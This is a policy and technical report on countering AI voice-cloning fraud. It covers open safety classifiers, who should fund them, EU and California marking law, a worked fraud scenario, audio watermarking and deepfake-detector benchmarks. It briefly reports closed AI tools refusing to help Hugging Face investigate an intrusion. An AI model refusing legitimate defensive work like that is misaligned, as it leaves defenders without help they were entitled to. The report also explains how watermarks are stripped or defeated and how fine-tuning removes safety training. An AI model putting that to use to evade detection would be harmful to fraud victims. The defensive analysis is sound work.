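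OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also applies a policy that the operator writes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), it comes in two sizes, handles only text, and shows its reasoning so that a moderator can see how it reached a label. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has put the smaller model on its own servers (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Deploy gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on LiftWing*).

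The nonprofit ROOST mainly serves online platforms. It distributes free software for detecting harmful content, investigating and reviewing cases, and enforcing a platform's rules. It has also gathered several companies' open safety models, including Shieldstral and Roblox's tools. A small social network can use these without hiring a team to build its own.

All these tools protect an application or platform, its operator and its users. For example, Prompt Guard 2 could protect a hospital with a chatbot from a malicious document. But none of the tools checks a phone call to a bank, and they don't help a hospital that uses no AI, even though attackers may use AI against it.

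Cisco's Antares is closer to a tool for defenders. A security team gives it a description of a known type of software flaw. The model searches the code, opens promising files, drops searches that lead nowhere, and returns a ranked list of suspect files with a record of its steps. It doesn't write the fix, and Cisco says teams still need expert review and their other security tools. The two published versions are small enough to run on local machines, so a maintainer can keep private code in-house.

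Cisco reports that its models beat a dozen larger ones on a test of 500 such searches. Cisco also designed the test, so independent results would be useful. Antares also shows that a security vendor doesn't need to train a model from scratch, since the smaller version is built on a Granite model from IBM, according to Cisco's *Antares-350M*. Meta's nearest equivalent is its audio detector, which Zendesk uses to check for cloned voices of customers or executives, according to Meta's *Llama Defenders Program*.

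### Paying for tools that cover every model

A detector trained on speech from many models works better against attackers who switch models than a separate detector from each developer does. Its makers also pay the fixed costs once, and smaller banks can use it.

Defenders can protect themselves without help from the developer of the attacker's model. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives a concrete example, Hugging Face's response to an intrusion into its systems. Closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore used GLM-5.2, running on its own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. NVIDIA has an interest in the story because it sells the chips that such models run on and founded the alliance to promote open tools.

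If every bank relies on the same detector, a fraudster who gets past it at one bank can use the same trick at the others. NVIDIA argues that open tools avoid a single point of failure because many people can adapt them, but that works only if banks do adapt them or buy from different suppliers. Even when a tool is free, the organisation under attack still has to do part of the work, such as installing updates. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

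Funding is difficult because, as Bengio and colleagues noted, each beneficiary would prefer someone else to pay. So far AI companies have covered much of the cost voluntarily. ROOST began with $28.5 million in money and donated services. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* gives a slightly lower figure and lists Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among the backers. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source software security, contributed by Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. A US government programme, *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems* (2026), offers grants for open tools, including machine-learning models, and doesn't require recipients to match the money.

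None of this money is specifically for voice fraud. The Linux Foundation's donors are all American, so they don't include Z.AI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Chinese developers of several leading open-weight models. A compulsory charge on developers would be fairer in principle than relying on voluntary donations, but a government could collect it only from companies that do business in its territory.

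Banks look like the most dependable source of money for voice detection, because they have direct losses to reduce and already have trade bodies through which to share the cost. Phone companies carry the calls and could contribute too. Small banks may need help from a regulator or a larger partner. Public money makes more sense for software maintainers, since many work unpaid on code that thousands of companies use, and those companies should contribute as well. NVIDIA's alliance calls on both companies and governments to invest in shared test data, attack simulators and similar resources for AI defence.

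### When the maker changes course

Building a tool is often easier to fund than maintaining it. Meta trained its Prompt Guard 2 classifier on a large collection of known attacks. Attackers invent new ones, so the classifier will probably become less effective unless someone keeps adding to the collection.

Meta's own tools show how unclear responsibility can become. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta told developers to deploy Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield with Llama or any other language model, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows. The company then mixed open and proprietary releases and turned to a new model family called Muse. Its next open model, Muse Glimmer, came more than a year later, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* again strongly recommends "additional guardrails". The model's documentation, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer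 30B*, suggests having a person confirm irreversible actions but doesn't name Llama Guard, Prompt Guard or any other guard tool.

Meta had not shut down the older tools. In June 2026 Meta had archived its public code for Llama 3 and Code Llama but not PurpleLlama, its collection of security tools. In September, a menu beside Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* still listed Llama Protections and the Llama Defenders Program. But the listing doesn't mean anyone is retraining the classifiers, and Meta's instructions for Prompt Guard 2 cover Llama 3 and Llama 4 but don't mention Muse.

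A company that installed Prompt Guard 2 can technically use it with Muse Glimmer, because the guard only reads text and labels it. But the company can't tell whether Meta has tested the two together or will respond to next year's jailbreaks. Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much more capable model, makes these questions more pressing.

Defenders who rely on a host to run a tool can lose access if the host stops offering it. According to LLM Gateway's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Groq, a company that runs models for others, stopped offering Llama Guard 4 on 29 March 2026. A customer with its own copy could keep using it, as Wikimedia could keep using gpt-oss-safeguard if OpenAI lost interest in it, but someone would still have to improve the model.

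In principle, anyone can take over a tool whose weights are public. The licence can complicate this. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Llama Guard comes with Meta's own terms. Missing training data is a bigger obstacle, because a volunteer who inherits a detector needs the old examples to check that a fix for one attack hasn't made it vulnerable again to another. For this reason, it was useful that Roblox published its test set along with its guard.

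ROOST reports in its review of 2025 that it has taken donations of source code from companies and revived "orphaned but critical projects". Having a nonprofit adopt tools in this way is probably the most promising arrangement for those that many organisations need but no one company has a lasting reason to maintain. Tech Policy Press cautions, however, that open-source projects can have unclear responsibilities and security gaps. A nonprofit with a few large donors can also lose their support. A bank choosing a detector should therefore ask who will retrain it, with what data and money, and who will take over if the maker stops. It should also keep a second detector ready.

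Based on these arguments, the table assigns the job of building each protection to the party with the necessary access or knowledge, and maintaining it to whoever has a lasting reason to pay for it.

| Protection | Best placed to build it | Who should maintain it and pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, safety training and tests before release | Releasing developer | The developer | Only the developer has the model at that stage |
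| Sample output for training detectors | Releasing developer | The developer | One set of samples saves many detector makers the same work |
| New tests of a modified model | Whoever modified it | The same party | They know what they changed |
| Removal of banned models | Platform that distributes the files | The platform | It controls the download page |
| Monitoring and filtering of requests to a hosted model | Platform that runs the model | The platform, from customers' fees | It receives the requests and can close accounts |
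| Guard around an application | AI developer or security vendor, with changes by the deploying company | The deploying company | It knows its users and what its product should allow |
| Voice detector for banks and phone companies | Security vendor or nonprofit | Banks and phone companies, with help for smaller ones | It has to cover speech models from every developer |
| Scanner for flaws in widely used software | Security vendor or nonprofit | Governments and companies that use the software | Many maintainers can't afford it |
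| Call-backs before urgent transfers | The bank | The bank | It controls the payment, whatever model made the voice |
| Shared tool that its maker has dropped | Nonprofit such as ROOST | Governments, AI companies and the tool's users | Its upkeep shouldn't depend on one company's product plans |

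## Checking what the law already requires

The law requires only some of these jobs. In the European Union and California, a developer who offers a voice-cloning system to the public must mark the speech it generates and give people a way to check for the mark. Neither jurisdiction requires the developer to supply a detector that works after someone has removed the mark, which a bank needs to catch a careful fraudster. Federal review of new models in the United States is voluntary, and China's labelling rules apply more clearly to online services than to publishers of weights.

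Several dates moved in 2025 and 2026, so many older summaries are wrong. In early December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| China's labelling rules | Online services, platforms and their users | 1 September 2025 |
| EU marking duty, new systems | Anyone who provides a generative system | 2 August 2026 |
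| EU marking duty, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| California's marking duty and free checking tool | Developers with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| The same, as amended | All developers of publicly accessible systems | 30 September 2026 |
| California's rule for sites that host weights | Hosting platforms | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code's deadline for compatible detectors | Companies that sign the code | 2 February 2027 |
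| US review before release | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Order signed 2 June 2026 |

### Marking generated content in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take cost into account.

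Article 50's transparency obligations also apply to AI systems that are given away. In Springlex's unofficial copy of the article, *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Legal commentaries by William Fry and Conventus Law on the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 report that systems under free and open-source licences remain fully subject to Article 50.

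It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as a system. Conventus Law explains that Article 50 applies to AI systems, while Article 53 applies to models. According to William Fry, the draft only encouraged model developers not formally bound by Article 50 to build marking into their models. A developer who publishes only the weights of a voice model can therefore argue that the duty starts with whoever builds a usable product from them. That argument is much weaker if the developer also supplies the program that runs the model, or a web page where people can try it.

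A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use the marking that came with it but must still show that the marking works, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's description of the final guidelines. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026 and said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. The duties in the Act itself did not have to wait for the guidelines to be adopted.

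The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026). Its best-known change postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it delayed the marking duty only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Their deadline was 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026), which has also passed. Developers don't have to mark content that was circulating before 2 August, although the law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission recommends it where feasible. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Faegre Drinker reports that fines for failing to mark content can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

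### What the EU code says about detectors

Article 50 requires only that output be detectable. The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) calls the code voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A developer who doesn't sign must still comply with Article 50 in some other way.

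The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for two marks on most audio, digitally signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark in the sound itself. If a fraudster plays a clip to a bank over the phone, the metadata stays with the file, so only the watermark could reach the bank. Developers must test whether their marking survives recompression, pitch changes, and playback through a speaker into a microphone, all of which resemble what happens on a call. They must also assess how well it withstands deliberate removal.

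Each signatory must then provide a free way to detect its own marks, as a public specification, software or an online service. The general public must have access to the detector if they may come across the content. A developer with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use when the service is expensive to run, but regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get unlimited free use.

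Banks and phone companies are not on that list. A small developer, though not a large one, could therefore charge a bank that checked thousands of calls a day, and the code requires any fee to be reasonable. The privacy terms suit banks better. A detection service may use an uploaded recording only to look for marks, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards.

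A bank also can't know which model a caller has used, so without some coordination it would have to run every developer's watermark detector on every call. By 2 February 2027, signatories must therefore adopt at least one way of making their detectors work together. They could use a common method of sending queries, a readable pointer in the content to the right detector, a detector that several developers share, or something comparable.

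The code partly addresses the problem of abandoned tools. A developer who retires a detector must replace it with one that still recognises older content. If the developer goes out of business without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. The code does not require the developer to give anything to the banks that relied on the detector.

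When a clip has no mark left, signatories may offer what the code calls forensic detection, which is similar to a generated-content detector but covers only the developer's own system or model. This is optional because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider such detectors mature enough to meet the Act's standards. Developers who offer one may limit its results to verified experts. The code lists regulators, police, journalists and researchers among these experts but, again, not banks.

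Signatories must forbid users from removing metadata marks, but open-source developers need only mention good practice in their documentation, because a prohibition could conflict with an open licence. Signatories also promise not to supply or advertise tools for getting around the marks, but this promise doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed.

### What the open-source exemption covers

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models is in Article 53, so it does not affect the marking duty. The exemption applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

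Many voice models probably fall below this line. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a voice model with a billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, that gives

6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21,

or about 6% of the threshold. The developer of such a model has no Article 53 duties to be exempt from.

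According to the law firm Slaughter and May, larger models can qualify for the exemption if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta's Llama licence forbade military ones, may not meet this test. Exempt developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

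A developer loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are most relevant to open-weight models that are good at hacking. They could lead a developer to delay or cancel a release, but they don't oblige it to build a scanner for the software maintainers the model puts at risk.

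People who modify a general-purpose model take on its developer's duties only if the change is significant, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. Cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training could well count as minor, even though it matters a great deal to criminals. Article 50 is stricter about modified systems, since anyone who offers one to the public under their own name can become its provider.

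### California after the 2026 amendment

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) gives the text of the amendment that moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for hosting platforms. On 30 September 2026, a further amendment, SB 1000, rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect, so earlier descriptions are out of date on most of the points that matter here.

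The largest change is in who has to comply. The Act used to cover only developers with more than a million monthly users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026). The three graduate students with a voice-cloning model would have been exempt in August and are probably covered now. The Act defines a generative system broadly and describes a hosting platform as a site that offers a system's code or weights for download. This makes it much harder than under EU law to argue that a weights file is a model rather than a system.

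A covered developer must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must identify the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and it must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. If a user can turn off an open-weight model's disclosure by deleting one line of code, the developer has to argue that nothing harder to remove was feasible.

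The developer must also offer a free tool that checks whether the developer's system made a clip. SB 1000 renamed this from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool reads the hidden disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that developers may now rely on another company's tool and limit access to prevent malicious use. The tool has to accept requests from other software, so a bank could connect its own systems to it.

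An earlier version of the Act, described by TechInformed, gave the mark more formal protection through licence terms. Developers had to require licensees to keep the marking ability, and had to revoke within 96 hours the licence of anyone they knew had disabled it. The revocation rule suited open-weight models badly, because a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 is irrevocable. The developer now has to tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the licence. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, it has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General. But the Act doesn't require developers to look for violations, and they can't send a notice to someone they can't identify.

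From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures. This is the most useful provision for a bank, because the platform can remove a copy even when nobody can identify who posted it. The provision applies only if the platform knows about the copy, so a bank or detector maker that finds an unmarked voice model could send the platform a precise report. The platform would then find it hard to claim it didn't know.

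Starting the same day, large social networks, file-sharing sites and search engines will have to check content for standard origin data, and may not knowingly remove it. The Act excludes telecommunications services from this group, so the company carrying a fraudulent call has no such duty.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. For developers, each day counts as a separate violation, but the daily-counting provision doesn't mention hosting platforms. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty, so a defrauded bank can complain to them but can't collect it.

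### Federal review in the United States, and China's labelling rules

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests of the models (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order does not require developers to obtain a licence or permit (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

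An open-weight model could go through this review if its developer volunteered it. The law firm Steptoe notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and expects the term to include very capable general-purpose systems with advanced cyber abilities. That description depends on what a model can do, not how its developer releases it. But a narrow voice-cloning model probably wouldn't be covered, and a developer in China or anywhere else can decline the review.

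The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). This provision applies to attackers and does not change developers' duties.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require online services to add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels. The rules also forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so, which goes further than the promise that signatories make in the EU code. However, the rules regulate services offered to the public in China, and it is doubtful that they cover a developer who only publishes weights for people elsewhere to download. The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI covers open-weight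 releases, but it is voluntary guidance.

### One fraud, and who has broken which rule

Suppose a small French company publishes a voice-cloning model under Apache 2.0 on 1 October 2026, along with the program that runs it. The program watermarks every clip, and the company offers a free detector for the watermark. A stranger deletes the watermarking code and posts the altered version on a hosting platform under a pseudonym. In November a fraudster downloads it, clones a director's voice and persuades a bank to transfer €400,000.

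The company has probably met its duties on marking and detection in both the EU and California, but its case is weaker on robustness. A regulator could say that a watermark anyone can delete in a minute was never robust, and that the company should have trained the model itself to produce the mark. The company would answer that the laws require only what is technically feasible, and that no marking can withstand a determined person who has the weights. How regulators settle this will decide whether Article 50 has much force for open-weight models. The company had no duty to monitor downloads, and California's 72-hour deadline never started because the company didn't know who the stranger was.

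The stranger has the clearest problem under the AI rules. By offering a complete system to the public under a chosen name, even for free, the stranger has arguably become a provider in the EU and a covered developer in California, and has broken the marking rules in both. The licence doesn't help the company here because Apache 2.0 allows modification. If the stranger had posted only bare weights, the case against them would be weaker in the EU but much the same in California.

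In November, the hosting platform had broken no marking rule. Article 50 applies only to providers and users of AI systems, and a site that only stores other people's files is neither. California's rule for hosts had not yet taken effect. If the altered version is still on the platform in January and someone has told the platform about it, the platform will be breaking California's rule.

The fraudster has committed fraud. The EU also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, so the fraudster has probably broken that rule too, though the penalty is unlikely to deter someone already stealing €400,000. Neither the phone company nor the bank has breached either of the marking laws. Banking and payment law may still apply to how the bank checked the transfer, and the bank could try suing the French company for negligence, but the marking laws don't settle either matter.

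Now suppose the stranger and the fraudster are the same person, who never publishes the altered copy. The company has done what it could, the platform has hosted only the marked version, and nobody has offered an unmarked system to the public. The bank has still lost the money, but no one apart from the fraudster has clearly broken any of these rules.

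## Building and testing a detector that a bank or phone company can use

In the last example, the fraudster deleted the watermarking code, so the French company's free detector would have found no watermark in the call. A generated-content detector might have caught it. But a bank takes so many genuine calls that even a small share of false alarms can give its staff more alerts than they can check. A detector that does well on clean test clips may also do much worse on a phone line.

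### How AudioSeal marks a clip and finds the mark

Meta's AudioSeal is a widely tested open watermark for speech. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained two neural networks together, a generator that makes the mark and a detector that looks for it. The generator doesn't produce speech. It takes a finished clip from any source and computes a very faint sound wave to add to it. If *s* is the original clip and *δ* is the mark, the marked clip is simply

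*s* + *δ*

Each round of training uses one-second clips and goes roughly like this:

1. The generator computes a mark and adds it to the clip.
2. The training program picks five windows of a tenth of a second. In most of them it wipes out the mark by restoring the original sound, inserting silence or splicing in another recording.
3. The program edits the clip, for example with noise, an echo, a filter or a change of speed. It picks the edits that the detector handles badly more often than the others.
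4. The detector gives each of the clip's 16,000 samples (the individual measurements that make up a second of sound) a probability of carrying the mark.
5. The program scores the result and adjusts both networks.

The score adds up several penalties, called losses. Some of them keep the mark inaudible. One compares the loudness of the mark with the loudness of the speech, separately for each short stretch of time and each band of frequencies:

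*l* = loudness(*δ*) − loudness(*s*)

People don't notice a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and at a similar pitch, so the generator can hide more of the mark where the speech is loud. The loss gives most weight to the places where the mark is easiest to hear, because making an inaudible part quieter wouldn't help.

Another loss teaches the detector to locate the mark. For sample *t*, let *p* be the detector's probability and let *y* be 1 if the mark is there and 0 if it isn't. The loss is the average over all samples of

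−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is large when the detector is confident and wrong. Because the program wiped out the mark in some windows, the detector has to learn where the mark starts and stops. This helps when a fraudster splices a few cloned words into a real recording. To judge a whole clip, the detector averages its probabilities and by default raises an alarm above 0.5.

In the 2024 tests, AudioSeal averaged 96% accuracy across unedited clips and 14 kinds of edits, while an older method, WavMark, averaged 85%. AudioSeal scored 100% after band-pass filtering and after resampling, both of which happen on phone lines, but only 61% after a filter removed low frequencies.

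The 96% figure overstates how well AudioSeal would work for a bank, because San Roman and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold separately for each edit, and a bank doesn't know how a clip was edited before it arrived. Their test of tracing clips to their source gives a more realistic figure. They fixed the false positive rate at 0.1%, and with only one possible source, so that any detection counted as a success, AudioSeal found 68% of the marked clips on average.

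### Later tests of the mark

AudioSeal has held up well against ordinary processing. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared seven audio configurations of openly available watermarks and found that AudioSeal best balanced quality and robustness. They work for a provenance company, and they tested routine changes such as compression, not deliberate attacks.

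Neural codecs can damage audio watermarks more than conventional codecs do. A codec compresses sound for transmission and restores it at the other end. A neural codec does this with a trained network that rebuilds the voice from a compact code, and the watermark can be lost in the process. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detector found every watermarked clip after MP3 and AAC compression. After one neural codec it found between 55% and 91%, depending on the setting, and after another it found none. *NeuMark* (2026) also reports severe losses.

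*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that whether a watermark survives depends heavily on which codecs its designers used in training. Reverberation remained a problem even for the better versions, which matters if a fraudster plays a cloned voice aloud into a handset. All three papers promote their own watermarks, which gives the researchers a reason to emphasize AudioSeal's weaknesses, but the results broadly agree.

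Meta has also tested audio watermarking for short videos. Lumpert (2025), in *Productionizing Audio Watermarking for Short-Form Video*, reports that accuracy rose with the strength of the watermark, from 73.5% at a quarter of full strength to 90.5% at half strength and 99.5% at full strength. An automatic measure of sound quality hardly changed, but the team still preferred half strength as a compromise and found audibility difficult to assess.

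Repeated encoding reduced accuracy more. When the team generated the mark at a high sampling rate, accuracy fell from 99.5% after one encoding to 53.5% after two, little better than guessing. Generating it at a lower rate, which kept the mark out of the high frequencies, raised accuracy after two encodings to 90.5%. Background music also lowered accuracy, from 89% to between 73.5% and 79%. Phone calls differ from short videos, but a call that crosses two networks may also be encoded more than once.

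An attacker can often remove a watermark, especially with a copy of the detector, so San Roman and colleagues advise keeping the detector's weights confidential.

### Marks for models that anyone can modify

AudioSeal adds a watermark after the speech model generates a clip, so anyone running an open-weight model can skip that step. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains the alternative, which is to train the watermark into the weights so that the model's ordinary output carries it.

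Meta's Stable Signature is a method of this kind for images. It retrains the part of an image generator that produces the final picture. *OpenStamp* (2026) does something similar for text by altering the last layer of a language model. Because both methods change the model itself, the user has no separate watermarking step to skip.

But people who download a model often change its weights for ordinary reasons, and a useful watermark has to survive all of these changes. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists fine-tuning, merging with other models, pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

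Even the best text watermarks so far weaken when a model is fine-tuned. With the watermark in *OpenMarkX*, a detector recognised 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but only 37% after 1,500. The figures for the best earlier methods were 48% and 23%. All these figures allow a false positive rate of 5%, or 50,000 wrong flags per million unmarked items. A speech model might keep its watermark better or worse than a text model.

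| | Mark added by separate code | Mark trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | AudioSeal | Stable Signature for images, OpenStamp for text |
| What it can mark | Clips from any speech model | Only the output of that model |
| Can someone with the weights skip it? | Yes, by not running the code | Only by changing the weights |
| Effect of ordinary fine-tuning | None, if the code still runs | Can weaken it badly |
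| How the developer improves it | Releases new marking code | Releases a new version of the model |

For a developer who publishes a voice model, a watermark trained into the model is the better default because it also marks audio generated by people who never think about watermarks. It still doesn't replace a detector that works on audio without a watermark.

### Training a detector that needs no mark

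To build a detector for generated speech, developers collect genuine recordings and clips from many speech models, label each one, and typically cut them into pieces of about four seconds. A neural network scores how likely each piece is to be synthetic, and training adjusts the network when the score is wrong. Many recent detectors start from a large speech model trained on unlabelled recordings, so they need fewer labelled ones. The developer then sets the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

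The network learns its own cues for telling synthetic speech from real speech, and those cues may be incidental. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a classifier for detecting speech from Voicebox, one of Meta's own models. The classifier separated Voicebox clips from original recordings perfectly. When they also passed the genuine speech through a vocoder, the component that turns a speech model's output into sound, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, apparently because it had been relying on traces of the vocoder.

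Similarly, if most of the synthetic training clips carry a watermark, the detector may learn to spot the watermark and then miss a clone without one. Buyers can check for this with the unmarked clips that Müller and Debus published.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their equal error rate. Raising a detector's threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) explains that the equal error rate is the rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. A rate of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Even a rate of 1%, which looks excellent in a research paper, means wrongly flagging one genuine call in a hundred.

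### New generators, real recordings and phone lines

Academic tests became outdated quickly. All six specialised detectors in *DetectZoo* (2026) scored an AUC above 0.978 on ASVspoof, a well-known test set from 2019. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that people had actually encountered. Its 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, came mostly from users of social media and a free checking service. The AUC of open-source audio detectors, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, was 48% lower on average than on older tests. One detector, AASIST, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

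Retraining on part of the new collection helped a lot and brought the best open-source detector to 86% accuracy. The best commercial detector reached 89% but still missed 16% of the fakes, and even these figures may overstate its performance. When the labellers couldn't trace a clip's source, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it, so some labels partly reflect what commercial detectors can already find.

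*ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent and even harder collection, with clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms in 14 languages. One detector that combined a large speech model with AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.15% on the 2019 set, 7.25% on an earlier collection of English clips from YouTube, and 49.4% on the new one. Different training data cut the last figure to 27.7%, which is still far too high for a bank.

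Results varied widely by language. AASIST had an error rate of about 5% in Hungarian and 54% in Ukrainian. Another detector did very well in Hebrew and worse than chance in French. Some languages had few clips, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a buyer clearly can't infer performance in one language from results in another. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's report, cites a study of Indian languages in which error rates ranged from 8% to 93%.

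New speech models are one cause of these failures, because they leave different traces from those a detector was trained on. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), detection performance fell sharply on speech from eight recent generators not in the training data. *VoiceWukong* tested 12 detectors on clips from 34 voice tools, and only one had an equal error rate below 20%.

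The phone line is another cause, because traditional calls carry only a narrow band of frequencies and compression removes more detail. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), one detector's equal error rate varied by 13 percentage points across seven transmission conditions. Calling apps also alter the voice by suppressing noise. To capture these effects in *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent speech through Zoom and other platforms and compiled about 600 hours of recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector may also flag an honest customer's speech as fake, because some apps compress genuine speech with neural codecs like those inside speech generators.

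Detector makers can account for the effects of phone lines by training on audio that has been through phone networks. According to a summary of *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, this improved accuracy by 39% in the laboratory and 57% on a real-world test. It helped more than using a larger model, which is useful for vendors that can't afford one.

Commercial detectors look much better in the latest comparison. Vendors routinely report about 99% accuracy on their own test sets, according to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, so Podonos scores every system on the same 4,524 English clips and keeps the answers private. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the results of 29 October 2026 in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Their company's two detectors made three errors each, and 13 of the 28 systems exceeded 95% accuracy, up from two in May.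 The best of the ten detectors listed only as open-source missed 59% of the fakes.

The commercial systems also made very different kinds of error, which a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss. Hive's missed 30.5% of fakes and flagged 2.4% of genuine clips as fake, while Reality Defender's missed 3.6% of fakes and flagged 53.7% of genuine clips.

These scores are still little guide to how well the detectors work on phone calls. The genuine clips come from public collections of fairly clean speech, and most vendors now run their own detector and submit the answers. Each vendor also sees its result before deciding whether to publish it, so the weakest results may never be published. Podonos has made versions of the clips that imitate landline and mobile calls, but by the end of October no results for them were public. The leading detectors may well work on phone lines, but a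 bank would have to test them itself to find out.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are synthetic fraud and the other 999,900 are genuine. A detector that catches 95% of the fraud raises 95 true alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, it also raises 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are for honest callers, even though the detector seems accurate. The table shows what happens as the false positive rate falls, assuming staff spend five minutes on each alarm.

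| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% | 16 hours |

Cutting the false positive rate changes these shares far more than catching the last five frauds would, so a bank should usually accept a few more missed frauds in return for far fewer false alarms.

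At a false positive rate of 1%, a flagged call is about 94 times as likely to be fraud as a call picked at random. A weak alarm like this can justify a quick call-back, but not freezing someone's account.

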